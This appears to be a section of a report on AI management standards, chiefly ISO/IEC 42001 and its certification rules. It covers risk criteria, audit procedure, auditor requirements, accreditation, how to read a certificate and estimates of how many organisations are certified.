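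The organisation also sets its own criteria for technical performance. Annex B gives the example of the F1 score, which combines the share of a system's positive results that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The organisation decides whether F1 is a suitable measure and what score the system should reach. If the system fails to meet the criteria, the guidance recommends reconsidering or managing factors such as the intended use and the performance requirements. An organisation could therefore respond to a failed test by lowering the required score, as long as it also considers how to address the effects on people.

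### Two agencies with the same model

This invented example shows the effect of that freedom. Agency A is the recruitment agency from the earlier examples, and Agency B is a competitor that uses the same CV-screening model. Both test the model on the same 2,000 CVs, half from men and half from women, which experienced recruiters have judged equally strong. The model shortlists 300 of the men (30%) and 255 of the women (25.5%), so women are 0.85 times as likely as men to be shortlisted. In this example, the gap breaks no law where the agencies operate.

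| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured ratio | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Risk criterion | A ratio below 0.90 is unacceptable | A ratio below 0.80 is unacceptable |
| Result of the comparison | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| Decision | Stop using the model until the supplier improves it | Use the model |
| Controls | Recruiters read every CV | Monthly test; stop if the ratio falls below 0.80 |
| Remaining risk accepted by | Managing director | Managing director |
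| Conforms to these requirements? | Yes | Yes |

Each agency receives 20,000 applications a year, half of them from women. At Agency B, the model shortlists about 2,550 women, 450 fewer than if it shortlisted women at the same rate as men. At Agency A, recruiters spend about 1,670 hours reading CVs, at five minutes each. The recruiters may be biased too, and Agency A won't know unless it tests them.

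Both agencies set criteria, measured the risk, compared it with the criteria, documented the result and had a manager approve it. If the rest of their management systems meet the standard, both can obtain a certificate, and the certificates need not include the 0.85 or either criterion.

If Agency A resumes using the model because of its workload, without changing its criterion, an auditor can record a nonconformity. Agency B can use the same model on the same kind of applicants without receiving one. A company can therefore make an audit easier by committing to less.

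Agency B might also have started with a criterion of 0.90 and lowered it after seeing the result. It has to control changes to its documents, so an auditor should be able to find the earlier version and ask for an explanation. But no requirement forbids the change. The auditor would have much stronger grounds for objecting if Agency B had promised women and men an equal chance in its AI policy, rather than only "responsible recruitment", because the risk assessment process has to align with the policy.

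### The case for leaving the criteria open

The main argument for this design is that no single limit would suit everyone. ISO intends the standard for companies, public bodies and non-profits of any size, in any industry and for any AI application. A model that misses 5% of tumours could greatly improve detection in a clinic where doctors miss 15%, but make it dangerously worse where they miss 2%. Annex B therefore recommends considering how well people or other non-AI systems do the same job.

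Open criteria also help the standard to remain usable as technology changes. It sets no limits for a particular type of model, so ISO/IEC do not have to revise it each time developers release a new one. However, Dhiman sees a widening gap between AI governance frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, and AI agents. An organisation can put an agent through the process in Clause 6, but the standard gives little guidance on what could go wrong when software acts without a person approving each step.

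The third argument is that many organisations already have most of the processes they need. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a supply chain company, introduced an AI management system for an assistant based on large language models. The company compared the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 with its existing management systems, then aligned its ISO/IEC 27001 processes, especially those for data management and cybersecurity, with the new standard. It already rated risks by likelihood and impact. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) argues that an organisation with an information security management system can add one for AI with "minimal effort".

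That is probably true of document control, internal audits and management reviews, but not of impact assessment. Information security mostly protects an organisation's data and systems. Hackers who steal CVs from Agency B harm both the agency and the applicants, but the agency may lose nothing, and never notice, when its model passes over 450 women. A team that reuses its security risk register therefore needs to add harms that affect other people but not the organisation.

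### The case against it

Critics object that the standard certifies how an organisation handles risk, regardless of the level of risk. *CORTEX* (2025) points out that the standard has no technical taxonomy of AI failures and no risk measure for scoring systems. A buyer comparing the certificates of Agencies A and B therefore cannot tell from them which agency treats women more fairly.

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can fairly reply that it was never presented as setting limits on harm, and that those limits are a matter for lawmakers. That answers the charge that the standard itself is misleading, but it doesn't help a buyer who has only the certificate to go on, or an applicant in a country with weak discrimination law.

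The argument about flexibility is also weaker than it appears, because a standard could let organisations choose their own criteria and still require them to publish those criteria. IEEE 7001 lets the designer choose a transparency level, but each level has a fixed definition that a buyer can look up. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to make their AI policy and necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", and does not require them to publish their risk criteria. This is a more serious weakness than the lack of a ceiling, because a duty to disclose the criteria would have let outsiders see the difference between 0.90 and 0.80 while keeping the standard usable for every organisation.

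Another remedy is to assess the system separately. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes adding a separate security assessment while leaving the auditor's finding on conformity unchanged. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns that a certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the EU AI Act. It also describes a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that assessors use as a detailed questionnaire to examine a single AI application. Such an examination could show that the CV model favours men, but someone would still have to decide how large a gap to accept.

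### How a management system can go wrong

An organisation can limit the scope of its management system to its low-risk AI systems. Agency B could include the chatbot and the advertisement tool but leave out the CV model, which matters most to applicants. The standard requires the agency to consider the needs of interested parties when it sets the scope, so an auditor can ask why it left the model out. But the standard does not require an organisation to include its riskiest system. A client can protect itself by asking the agency for a list of all the AI systems it uses on the client's account and checking which are in scope.

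Some failures do break a requirement, which makes them easier to challenge. For example, the agency breaks one if its risk register lists only lawsuits, bad publicity and lost contracts, because it must also assess consequences for individuals and society. It also breaks one if its Statement of Applicability marks several controls "not applicable" without giving a reason.

Vague objectives are harder to deal with, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires AI objectives to be measurable only "if practicable", and an agency might claim that fairness can't be measured. The test on 2,000 CVs shows that at least one aspect of fairness can be measured, so an auditor should not accept "we will use AI fairly" as the agency's only objective for the model.

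Small organisations may also struggle to find an impartial internal auditor. If the manager who bought the CV model also audits its use, the agency will have trouble showing the objectivity that Clause 9 requires. ISO/IEC allow the agency to hire an external party to carry out the internal audit on its behalf.

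## Auditing the requirements

The recruitment agency from the last section now has a management system and wants a certificate for it. The certification body has to follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to anyone who certifies management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, which adds rules for AI. India's accreditation board, NABCB, lists both sets of rules clause by clause in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which it uses to check certifiers.

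### From application to certificate

The agency first tells the certification body what it wants certified, which work it outsources and whether a consultant helped build the system. The certification body checks that it has people with the right skills, works out how many days the audit needs and names the auditors. The agency can object to an auditor for a valid reason.

Stage 1 is mostly a review of documents. The auditors read the AI policy, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability to see whether the agency is ready for a full audit. LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a guide from a certification company, says this visit usually takes two days and includes a review with top management. If the agency has never carried out an internal audit, the auditors will identify that as a problem at this stage.

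The agency must also say in advance if it cannot show the auditors confidential material, such as source code or raw data. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the system properly without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access.

In stage 2, the auditors check whether the agency follows its own documents. They interview staff, watch them work and examine a sample of records. They might pick 50 rejected applicants and ask for the log of each decision, or ask a recruiter to show how she rereads rejected CVs. They also look at whether the system helps the agency meet its legal obligations, but the rules state that this "is not a legal compliance audit".

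A sample can easily miss a rare problem. Suppose the agency's logs are missing for 1% of rejected applicants. If the auditors choose 50 at random, they have a 61% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) of finding no missing log. If 5% are missing, the chance falls to 8%. Auditors must tell the client at the closing meeting that they saw only a sample, and LRQA warns its clients that finding no problem in an area doesn't mean there is none.

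### Grading and correcting nonconformities

Auditors must link every nonconformity to a specific requirement and describe the evidence for it. They must not record it as an "opportunity for improvement", a milder finding that the client can ignore. They also must not suggest the cause or the solution, because that would be advising the client they are auditing.

LRQA grades nonconformities as major or minor. A major one means that part of the management system is missing or not working, or that the evidence raises significant doubt about whether the organisation can meet its objectives, its legal duties or the standard. A minor one is a weakness that has not yet had a significant effect.

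For example, if the agency forgot one bias test after an update to the CV model, an auditor would probably call the lapse minor. If nobody had ever run a test that the agency's own procedure requires, the auditor would almost certainly call it major. An auditor could classify three missed tests out of ten as either.

The agency has to find the cause of each nonconformity and propose a correction. For a major one, the certification body must verify the correction before it grants the certificate. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. For a minor one, the body only has to accept the agency's plan, so a newly certified organisation may still have minor nonconformities to fix. Nobody who carried out the audit may decide whether to grant the certificate.

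### Surveillance and recertification

The certification body must return within 12 months of its decision and at least once every calendar year, except in years when it recertifies the client. LRQA normally visits every six months. These surveillance audits look at internal audits, complaints, earlier nonconformities and changes to the system, but do not have to cover everything again. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, they take a third as long as the initial audit.

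Between visits, the agency must report anything that may affect its ability to meet the standard. The examples in the rules include new owners, new key managers and major changes to the management system, but not a new version of the CV model. The agency could argue that its management system had not changed and wait for the next visit, even though the new version might treat applicants quite differently.

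If LRQA finds a major nonconformity during surveillance, it normally makes a special visit within three months. A certification body must suspend the certificate if a client persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses to allow the audits. A suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the client hasn't solved the problem by then, it loses all or part of its certification. The certification body can also visit at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint.

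In the third year, a recertification audit covers all the requirements again. If the certificate expires before recertification is complete, the agency has six months to finish the outstanding work. After that, it needs at least a new stage 2 audit.

### Who may audit an AI management system

ISO/IEC 42006 requires an auditor to have at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection and one year related to AI (ISO, 2025). The auditor also needs 24 hours of training that covers AI management system audits, and recent experience of auditing other management systems. The audit team as a whole must know every control in Annex A and the technologies its client uses. It must also be able to trace a serious incident that harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed.

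One year of AI-related experience is not much for an auditor who has to judge a bias test. A team can divide the technical knowledge among its members, but a small client may get only one or two auditors.

The team leader should have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits under an experienced auditor. Few people had done this when the rules came out in 2025, so three information security audits count instead until the end of 2027. Until then, a team leader may have little experience of auditing AI.

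ISO/IEC 42006 also bans the certification body from advising its clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. The body may not carry out its clients' internal audits, even under another name, or outsource the certification work to another organisation.

The rules on scope are perhaps the most useful addition. ISO/IEC 42001 itself does not require the agency to include its riskiest system, but ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to ensure that the scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system". An auditor could use this to object if the agency left out the CV model. The agency could reply that "the AI system" means only the systems it chose to include, and the wording does not clearly settle which reading is correct.

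### How many days an audit takes

ISO/IEC 42006 sets the audit time in an annex that certification bodies must use. The time depends on how many people work with AI and on the organisation's role. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) lists the roles as AI producer, developer or provider, user, and a combination of these. The figures below come from *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a page by the audit firm Sensiba, which attributes them to ISO/IEC 42006.

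| People working with AI | Producer | Developer or provider | User | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 16–25 | 7 days | 4.5 days | 4.5 days | 9.5 days |
| 46–65 | 10 days | 7 days | 7 days | 13 days |
| 126–175 | 13 days | 9 days | 9 days | 17.5 days |

Part-time work with AI counts as a share of a full-time job. Suppose 60 of the agency's 150 staff are recruiters who spend a quarter of their time on tasks that involve AI, so they count as 15 people. Four employees manage the AI systems full-time and two contractors do so half-time, which adds five more, for a total of 20.

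The agency is both a user and a provider of AI, so it probably has several roles, which would make the starting point 9.5 auditor-days. If it counted only as a user, the starting point would be 4.5.

The certification body then adjusts the time. NSAI, Ireland's national standards authority, applies percentages for factors such as regulated sectors, complex systems and high-risk uses. If the certification body added 20% for automated screening of job applicants (an invented figure), the initial audit would take 11.4 days. Two surveillance audits, each a third as long, would take 3.8 days each, for a total of 19 days before recertification.

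So two auditors would spend just under six days each on the initial audit, including writing the report. In that time they have to cover all the clauses, the controls the agency adopted and three AI systems. They can check whether someone ran a bias test, but they are unlikely to have time to design and run their own.

The headcount also affects the price, so a client has a reason to keep it low. If the agency said its recruiters spent only 5% of their time on AI, its headcount would fall from 20 to eight and the starting point from 9.5 days to 6.5. An auditor should ask how the agency arrived at the 5% figure.

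### Who accredits the certifiers

National authorities started at different times:

- In the US, ANAB opened its accreditation programme in January 2024, according to ANSI. ANAB now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements.
- In Canada, the Standards Council of Canada accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, reported this in September 2025.
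- In the UK, UKAS gave its first accreditation to BSI, as BSI (2025) announced on 17 November. BSI already had accreditation from RvA, the Dutch authority, and BSI (2026) added ANAB's in March.
- In Australia and New Zealand, Intertek SAI Global was the first certifier to gain accreditation, according to JASANZ's *Celebrating out first AI Management System Accreditation*.
- In India, NABCB has published criteria for certifiers and a checklist for assessing them.

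More certifiers are likely to follow. During its pilot, UKAS reported that seven were close to finishing and 12 more had started. The pilot has since ended, and UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* says applications remain open.

Before July 2025, no authority could assess a certifier against the final text of ISO/IEC 42006. NABCB, for example, told certifiers to use the draft until then. Earlier accreditation shows that a certifier met the general rules for management systems, but it is weaker evidence that its auditors understood AI.

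### Four questions for each standard

Only ISO/IEC 42001 has this system of accredited audits, but a buyer or an internal auditor can examine work done under any of the standards. For one provision from each standard, the table shows what an auditor would want to see, whether two auditors would agree, whether an organisation can fail, and whether passing is evidence about harm. The answers are judgements based on the wording of the provisions and the examples in earlier sections.

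| Provision | What evidence would an auditor ask for? | Would two auditors agree? | Can an organisation fail? | Does passing say anything about harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 (2016 edition): a robot should not trust the wrong people | The ethical risk assessment, the model of who may control the robot, software tests and expert advice | On whether the tests passed, yes. On whether the control is "appropriate", often not | No, because it is guidance | A little: it suggests that the designers dealt with one hazard |
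| IEEE 7000: customers can give easy and informed consent to location tracking | The value register, the test results and a record of how the team chose the 20 customers | On the recorded result, yes. On whether the threshold is high enough, perhaps not | Yes, for example if the team never wrote a requirement for this value | A little: it shows that customers understood the notice, not that tracking is harmless |
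| IEEE 7001: level 2 for accident investigators | The log from a staged collision | Very probably | Yes, at this level, but the robot can still conform through level 1 for one group | Not directly: the log helps to explain an accident after it has happened |
| ISO/IEC 42001: keep event logs | The Statement of Applicability and the logs for a sample of applicants | On whether logs exist, yes. On whether they record enough, perhaps not | Yes, if the agency adopted the control. No, if it had good grounds to leave it out | No: the logs could be complete while the model favours men |

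IEEE 7001 and ISO/IEC 42001 both have a provision on logs, but an auditor would find the one in IEEE 7001 easier to check. Its Level 2 lists what the log must contain, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets the agency decide what to record, so the auditor has to judge whether that is enough for the agency's purposes.

Auditors can also disagree when a requirement has a numerical threshold. The retailer's notice passes if at least 18 of 20 older customers understand it. If 85% of all such customers would understand it, the notice would pass about 40% of tests, depending on who took part. Two auditors who each tested it on a different group of 20 would reach opposite results nearly half the time. A test with 200 customers would be much more reliable, but also more expensive.

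### Evidence on whether auditors agree

No published study seems to have had separate teams audit the same AI management system without seeing each other's findings. The evidence for the other standards is not much better. The two assessments of RoboTED shared authors, and the interviews about IEEE 7001 covered whether its levels were suitable, not whether a given system met them.

*CEDAR-42001* comes close to providing the materials for such a study. It breaks Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 audit questions, and software grades an assessor's answer to each. The same answers always produce the same grades, but the assessor still has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient and how serious a failure is. The paper acknowledges that assessors may disagree on these judgments.

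The paper tests the questions on Meridian Robotics, a fictional mobile robot maker with a file of policies and records. Meridian met the requirement in 143 of the 159 questions, or about 90%. The other 16 questions resulted in seven major nonconformities, eight minor ones and one opportunity for improvement. Even with 90% of the requirements met, the certification rules would require Meridian to correct all seven major nonconformities before it could get a certificate.

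The high share of positive answers would also make a study of agreement easy to misread. If two auditors each marked 90% of the questions as met, but picked them at random, they would still agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An agreement rate of 85% would therefore be barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance agreement, would be only 0.17, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A good study would report kappa and look separately at the major nonconformities, since these decide whether a company gets its certificate.

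### When companies choose and pay their auditors

Auditors may also know the right answer but not report it. An organisation that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses the certification body and pays its fees, so a strict auditor risks losing a client.

The best evidence on this problem comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year field experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their air and water pollution three times a year. The auditors needed certification from the regulator every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports.

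The experiment covered 473 plants in two regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could not choose a lenient one.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund. It was 45,000 rupees in the first year, while plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
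- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more. The fee was 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

The researchers also arranged repeat measurements at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. These showed that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The old price was also well below the estimated cost of a proper audit, which suggests that some auditors had not taken all their measurements.

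Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors. About six months after the last audits, the plants' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, and the dirtiest plants had improved the most.

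The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

There are reasons to expect less cheating in AI audits. A factory in Gujarat that broke the limits could lose its electricity supply, while a company that fails an ISO/IEC 42001 audit loses only its certificate, though it may lose a large contract as a result. Certification bodies also have to follow rules on audit time, which makes it harder for them to compete by doing almost no work, and someone other than the auditor has to approve each certificate.

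But Gujarat had safeguards too, and they failed. ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from selling advice to their clients, but it still lets clients choose and pay their certifier. Certifiers must periodically observe their auditors at work, and accreditation staff may also observe an audit. Auditors will probably be more careful than usual when they know they are being watched, which is why the repeat visits in Gujarat were unannounced.

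Dishonest or careless work would also be harder to detect in an AI audit. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again and compare the numbers. Someone who repeated an audit of the recruitment agency could check whether the logs existed, but on many other points could only compare one opinion with another.

An accreditation authority could still copy parts of the experiment. It could send a second audit team to a random sample of certified organisations and publish how often the two teams disagreed. This would also provide the missing evidence on reliability. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund would be a much bigger change, and companies would probably accept it only if a regulator required it.

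### The Cruise robotaxi

*CEDAR-42001* also applies its audit questions to a real accident. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi stopped, but then carried out a programmed manoeuvre to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath it. Remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre finished. Investigators later criticised Cruise's reporting of the accident as well as the car's behaviour.

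The public record contained enough evidence to answer 51 of the 159 questions. Fifty answers were nonconformities and one was positive. The other 108 questions remained open because investigators write about what went wrong and rarely describe routine work that went well. The result is therefore weak evidence about the rest of Cruise's management. Cruise could not have had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the time, since the standard came out two months after the accident.

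A conformity audit alone would have listed the failures by clause and severity, without showing that failures of the same grade can need different remedies. For example, one major nonconformity, under Clause 7.4 on communication, concerned what Cruise disclosed and requires better rules for talking to regulators. Another, under Clause 8.1 on operational control, concerned the manoeuvre after the collision and requires changes to the car's software.

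*CEDAR-42001* adds this information by assigning each finding to a part of the system, such as perception, decision-making or human supervision. It then rates how mature the relevant practice is and recommends an action. For the car's perception, for instance, it recommends testing in a wider range of scenarios.

The paper probably understates how informative an ordinary audit is. Auditors have to describe the evidence for every nonconformity in detail, so their report would have mentioned the manoeuvre as well as the clause number. But they could not have recommended how to change the software, and their report would normally have stayed confidential between Cruise and the certification body.

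The analysis also does not show that an audit would have prevented the accident. The assessor already knew what had happened and used the same public reports to find and interpret the failures. Auditors visiting Cruise a month before the accident would have seen a sample of its risk assessments and test records, and could have confirmed that it tested its software and had an emergency procedure. To find the design flaw, they would have had to ask what the car does after a collision, and then whether anyone had tested that response with a person still under the car.

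## Reading a certificate and counting who holds one

Audit reports are normally confidential, so a buyer or regulator usually sees only the certificate. It is often a single page showing who passed the audit, which activities it covered and when the certificate expires.

ANS Group, an IT services company in Manchester, has published the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate it received from LRQA. The table lists the entries in LRQA's *Certificate of Approval* (2025), with questions an ANS customer could ask about them.

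| Part of the certificate | Entry | What a customer could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | ANS Group Limited | Is this the company that will sign my contract? |
| Site | One address in Manchester | Does the system cover the people who will do my work? |
| Role | AI user | Will you also build or supply AI for me? |
| Scope | A licensed AI tool, Copilot, plus support, consulting and training for customers who use AI | Which other AI tools will you use on my account? |
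| Statement of Applicability | Version 8.0 | Which controls did you leave out, and is this still the current version? |
| Certifier | LRQA Limited | Which authority accredited LRQA for this standard, and when? |
| Dates | 19 September 2025 to 18 September 2028 | What did the latest surveillance audit find? |

### What the certificate attests

LRQA attests that ANS's management system for these activities met ISO/IEC 42001. It does not attest that Copilot gives accurate answers or treats people fairly, or that ANS uses it lawfully. ANS licenses Copilot from another company and cannot redesign it, but can decide which staff use it, what data they enter and who checks the results. The certificate is some evidence that ANS manages such decisions properly.

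The role matters because it limits what the audit covers. ISOQAR's *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), a guide from another certifier, defines the main roles. An AI producer designs, develops, tests and deploys products or services that use AI, and a developer is one type of producer. A provider offers these products or services to others, and a user uses them. LRQA certified ANS as a user, so if ANS offered to build a chatbot for a hospital, its certificate would be weak evidence that it could manage the project well.

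ISOQAR recommends that the scope statement name the role, the activities, their boundaries and the Statement of Applicability. One of its model statements covers a platform for checking and reporting sales and marketing data, used only by certain managers in the sales and marketing teams, so a reader can tell who uses the AI and for what.

Real scope statements can be much vaguer. LL-C's *Certificate* (2026), for the Danish company Auditdata, covers the use of AI to support "software development, operation, and continual improvement of products", as well as consulting and internal processes. It names no AI tool, so a customer cannot tell whether the audit covered only the AI that helps Auditdata's programmers or also any AI inside the products. The certificate also "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services", so Auditdata cannot use it to label its software as certified.

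The Japanese IT group NTT DATA chose a narrower scope. In November 2025 it gained certification as an AI provider for developing and supplying one product, the LITRON Generative Assistant. The certificate is useful to buyers of that assistant, because the management system covers its development and supply, but not to buyers of NTT DATA's other products.

In the small print on ANS's certificate, LRQA accepts no responsibility for losses caused by relying on the document, except to people who have a contract with LRQA. A customer who lost money after trusting the certificate would therefore probably have to claim against ANS.

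### Checking the certifier and the dates

An accreditation mark is the logo of a national authority, such as UKAS, usually printed near the certifier's logo. The accreditation has to cover ISO/IEC 42001, since a certifier may be accredited only for other standards, such as ISO 9001.

A certificate may also predate the certifier's accreditation. UKAS gave its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to BSI in November 2025, two months after LRQA certified ANS. LRQA has since gained UKAS accreditation, but cannot have had it when it issued this certificate. It may have had accreditation from another authority at the time, or may have issued a new certificate since, so a customer should ask.

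A certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate before it expires. Auditdata's certificate from LL-C gives 9 April 2027 as the latest date for its first surveillance audit. ANS's certificate has no such date, but under the certification rules its first surveillance audit was due by September 2026, so a customer can now ask for the result.

Public registers are less helpful than they should be. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of accreditation authorities that has since merged into a larger body, created a database called CertSearch and promoted it as a way for companies to check suppliers' certificates from within their own purchasing software (IAF, 2025). But Germany's accreditation authority, DAkkS, does not require certifiers to use it, and even voluntary publication there may break accreditation law (DAkkS, *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*).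 The absence of a German company's certificate from CertSearch is therefore no reason to suspect fraud.

Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) reports a search of 9,278 records in UKAS's online register. None mentioned ISO/IEC 42001, although BSI had announced its accreditation nine months earlier. Tesseract sells checks of suppliers' claims, so it benefits if buyers think checking is difficult, but anyone can repeat the search. A buyer can also ask the certifier for its schedule of accreditation. UKAS's 34-page *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for BSI, for example, lists the standards and scopes that the accreditation covers.

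Tesseract recommends asking a supplier for the certificate number, the date the certifier gained accreditation for this standard, and the Statement of Applicability or at least a list of the excluded controls. The list of exclusions is probably the most informative, because the certificate gives only the Statement's version number.

### How many organisations have one

There is no official worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO's annual survey counts certificates for management system standards, and IAF CertSearch (2025) publishes the results up to 2024. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024*, a summary by a certification company, lists 16 standards, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them. Low numbers alone do not explain the omission, since the survey includes ISO 29001, an oil and gas quality standard with only 26 certificates.

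The most specific estimate for 2026 is about 350 certified organisations worldwide by mid-year. It comes from *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), an article by NovelVista, a company that sells training in the standard. NovelVista attributes the figure to unnamed "industry compilations" and acknowledges that no official register exists. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the estimate includes certificates from unaccredited certifiers or counts a group with several certified subsidiaries more than once.

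Earlier figures are no better. A glossary by Explore Agentic gives roughly 16 certified AI companies in mid-2025 and over 100 certified organisations by late January 2026. The first figure covers only AI companies, so these two figures and NovelVista's can't be combined to show very fast growth. They support only the rough conclusion that there were probably hundreds of certified organisations by mid-2026.

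The national figures are more reliable but cover less. ISMS-AC's *2025年度 事業報告書*, the annual report of a Japanese accreditation body, counts four organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 on 31 March 2026. It includes only certificates from the two certifiers that ISMS-AC had accredited for the standard, both in January 2026. *AIMS適合性評価制度の概要* (Gunji, 2026), a presentation from the same body, lists NTT DATA, Godot and i-PRO as certified Japanese companies. Their certifiers were TÜV Rheinland, SGS and BSI, none of which ISMS-AC had accredited for the standard. Japan therefore probably had at least seven certified organisations.

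Gunji also lists how many certifiers each accreditation authority had approved by March 2026. ANAB had approved 11, IAS (another American authority) nine, Turkey's authority seven and South Korea's six. The ten authorities with figures had granted 47 accreditations in total, though some certifiers, such as BSI, have more than one. If NovelVista's estimate is about right, there were fewer than eight certified organisations per accreditation a few months later. Many certifiers seem to have entered the market in the hope of future demand.

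Gunji's examples of certified organisations include LG Electronics, the Chinese robot maker OrionStar, the IT company Infosys and some developers of frontier AI. SGS's *Certifying the First Legislative Body Worldwide Against ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) reports that Bahrain's Council of Representatives, the elected chamber of its parliament, is also certified.

### Comparison with older standards

The 2024 survey counted 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. If the estimate of 350 is roughly right, there are about 280 information security certificates for every organisation certified to ISO/IEC 42001.

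The figures for the older standards also need care. Between 2023 and 2024 the count rose by 76% for ISO 9001 and by 104% for ISO/IEC 27001. Much of the increase was probably due to more complete reporting rather than growth in the number of certified companies, because an IAF rule that certifiers should use CertSearch, the source of the survey data, took effect in October 2024. Some certificates are probably still missing because of the German exemption.

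A fairer comparison is with the early years of information security certification. Japan's scheme began in 2002, and ISMS-AC (2026) lists 144 certified organisations at the end of the first financial year, 423 after the second, 852 after the third and 1,583 after the fourth. ISO/IEC 27001 came out only in 2005, so the earliest certificates were for criteria that preceded it.

Japan alone had more organisations certified in information security after two years than the world may have had for AI management two and a half years after ISO/IEC 42001 was published. But the rules for AI certifiers came out only in July 2025, and many accreditations are more recent still. It is too early to conclude that the standard has failed to attract companies, especially since certificate counts leave out organisations that use it without an audit.

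### BS 8611 and the IEEE standards

Nobody can obtain a certificate for BS 8611, and there is no known accredited scheme for the IEEE 7000 series, so evidence of their use has to come from other sources. These include public tenders that ask for an ethical risk assessment, regulators' guidance that refers to the standard, and assessments that manufacturers publish. A tender would be the strongest evidence, because suppliers would have to carry out the assessment to win the contract.

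Researchers rather than robot makers led the published BS 8611 assessments covered earlier, of the fictional RoboTED and the real Purrble. These assessments show that the guide can be used, but not that the industry uses it. Industry use could be higher than the published assessments suggest, since a company has good reasons to keep a list of its robot's ethical hazards private. BSI's sales figures would not show how many companies use the guide either, because a company can buy it and never assess anything.

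For IEEE 7000, the public evidence of use consists of a few projects and the 43 people certified in the method in Austria. For IEEE 7001, it includes one experiment in which researchers based a service robot's features on the standard. The number of companies that use these or any other standards in the series is unknown, because a company can follow an IEEE standard without telling anyone. Counting CertifAIEd marks would not provide that number, since that programme has its own criteria.

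### Why organisations get certified

Companies usually say they want certification because others ask how they control their AI. KPMG Canada (2026) reports that business leaders, boards and regulators increasingly want to know who is accountable and whether the right controls are in place. It also says its own certification gave it experience to share with clients. For a firm that advises on AI governance, a certificate is partly an advertisement for its services.

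Some companies, including the AI video company Synthesia, also turned to ISO and IEC for guidance because governments had not adopted clear rules, according to the policy institute CEPA. NTT DATA describes AI governance as a "driver" for using AI, not a "brake", and includes it in its plan to expand the business.

Competition is another motive. Jose Bishop, who runs a certification company, told IT Brief Australia that businesses have long seen certification as necessary to stay competitive. Explore Agentic claims that buyers in regulated industries and in European procurement now routinely ask suppliers about ISO/IEC 42001, but gives little support for this. Almost all of these accounts come from organisations that hold certificates or sell related services, and they are unlikely to admit that a certificate was only for show.

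The evidence on how tenders affect certification is better for older standards. Accredia's *Relazione e bilancio 2025* (2026), the annual report of Italy's accreditation authority, explains that companies needed accredited ISO 9001 certification to bid for public tenders. As a result, certified sites became concentrated in construction. ISMS-AC also mentions tender conditions as a reason to get certified in information security.

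Incentives can also increase the number of certificates quickly. Italy has a national certificate for gender equality at work, and employers that hold it can pay lower social security contributions. According to Accredia, the number of certified sites rose from 823 in 2022 to 46,008 in 2025. ISO/IEC 42001 could spread similarly if governments rewarded certification or required it in tenders. A sudden rise would then mainly show that the certificate had become valuable to companies, whether or not they managed their AI better.

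### What the price of the documents does

Most of these documents cost money. BS 8611 costs £232, and ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for certifiers. IEEE 7000 is available as a free PDF.

The price of the standards hardly matters to a company that wants a certificate. The recruitment agency in the earlier example would need about 19 auditor-days before recertification, which would cost far more than a few documents. The price matters more to a small robot maker that only wants advice, and to people outside the certified company. A rejected applicant who suspected that the agency had broken ISO/IEC 42001 would have to buy the standard to check its exact wording, and still could not see the agency's audit report.

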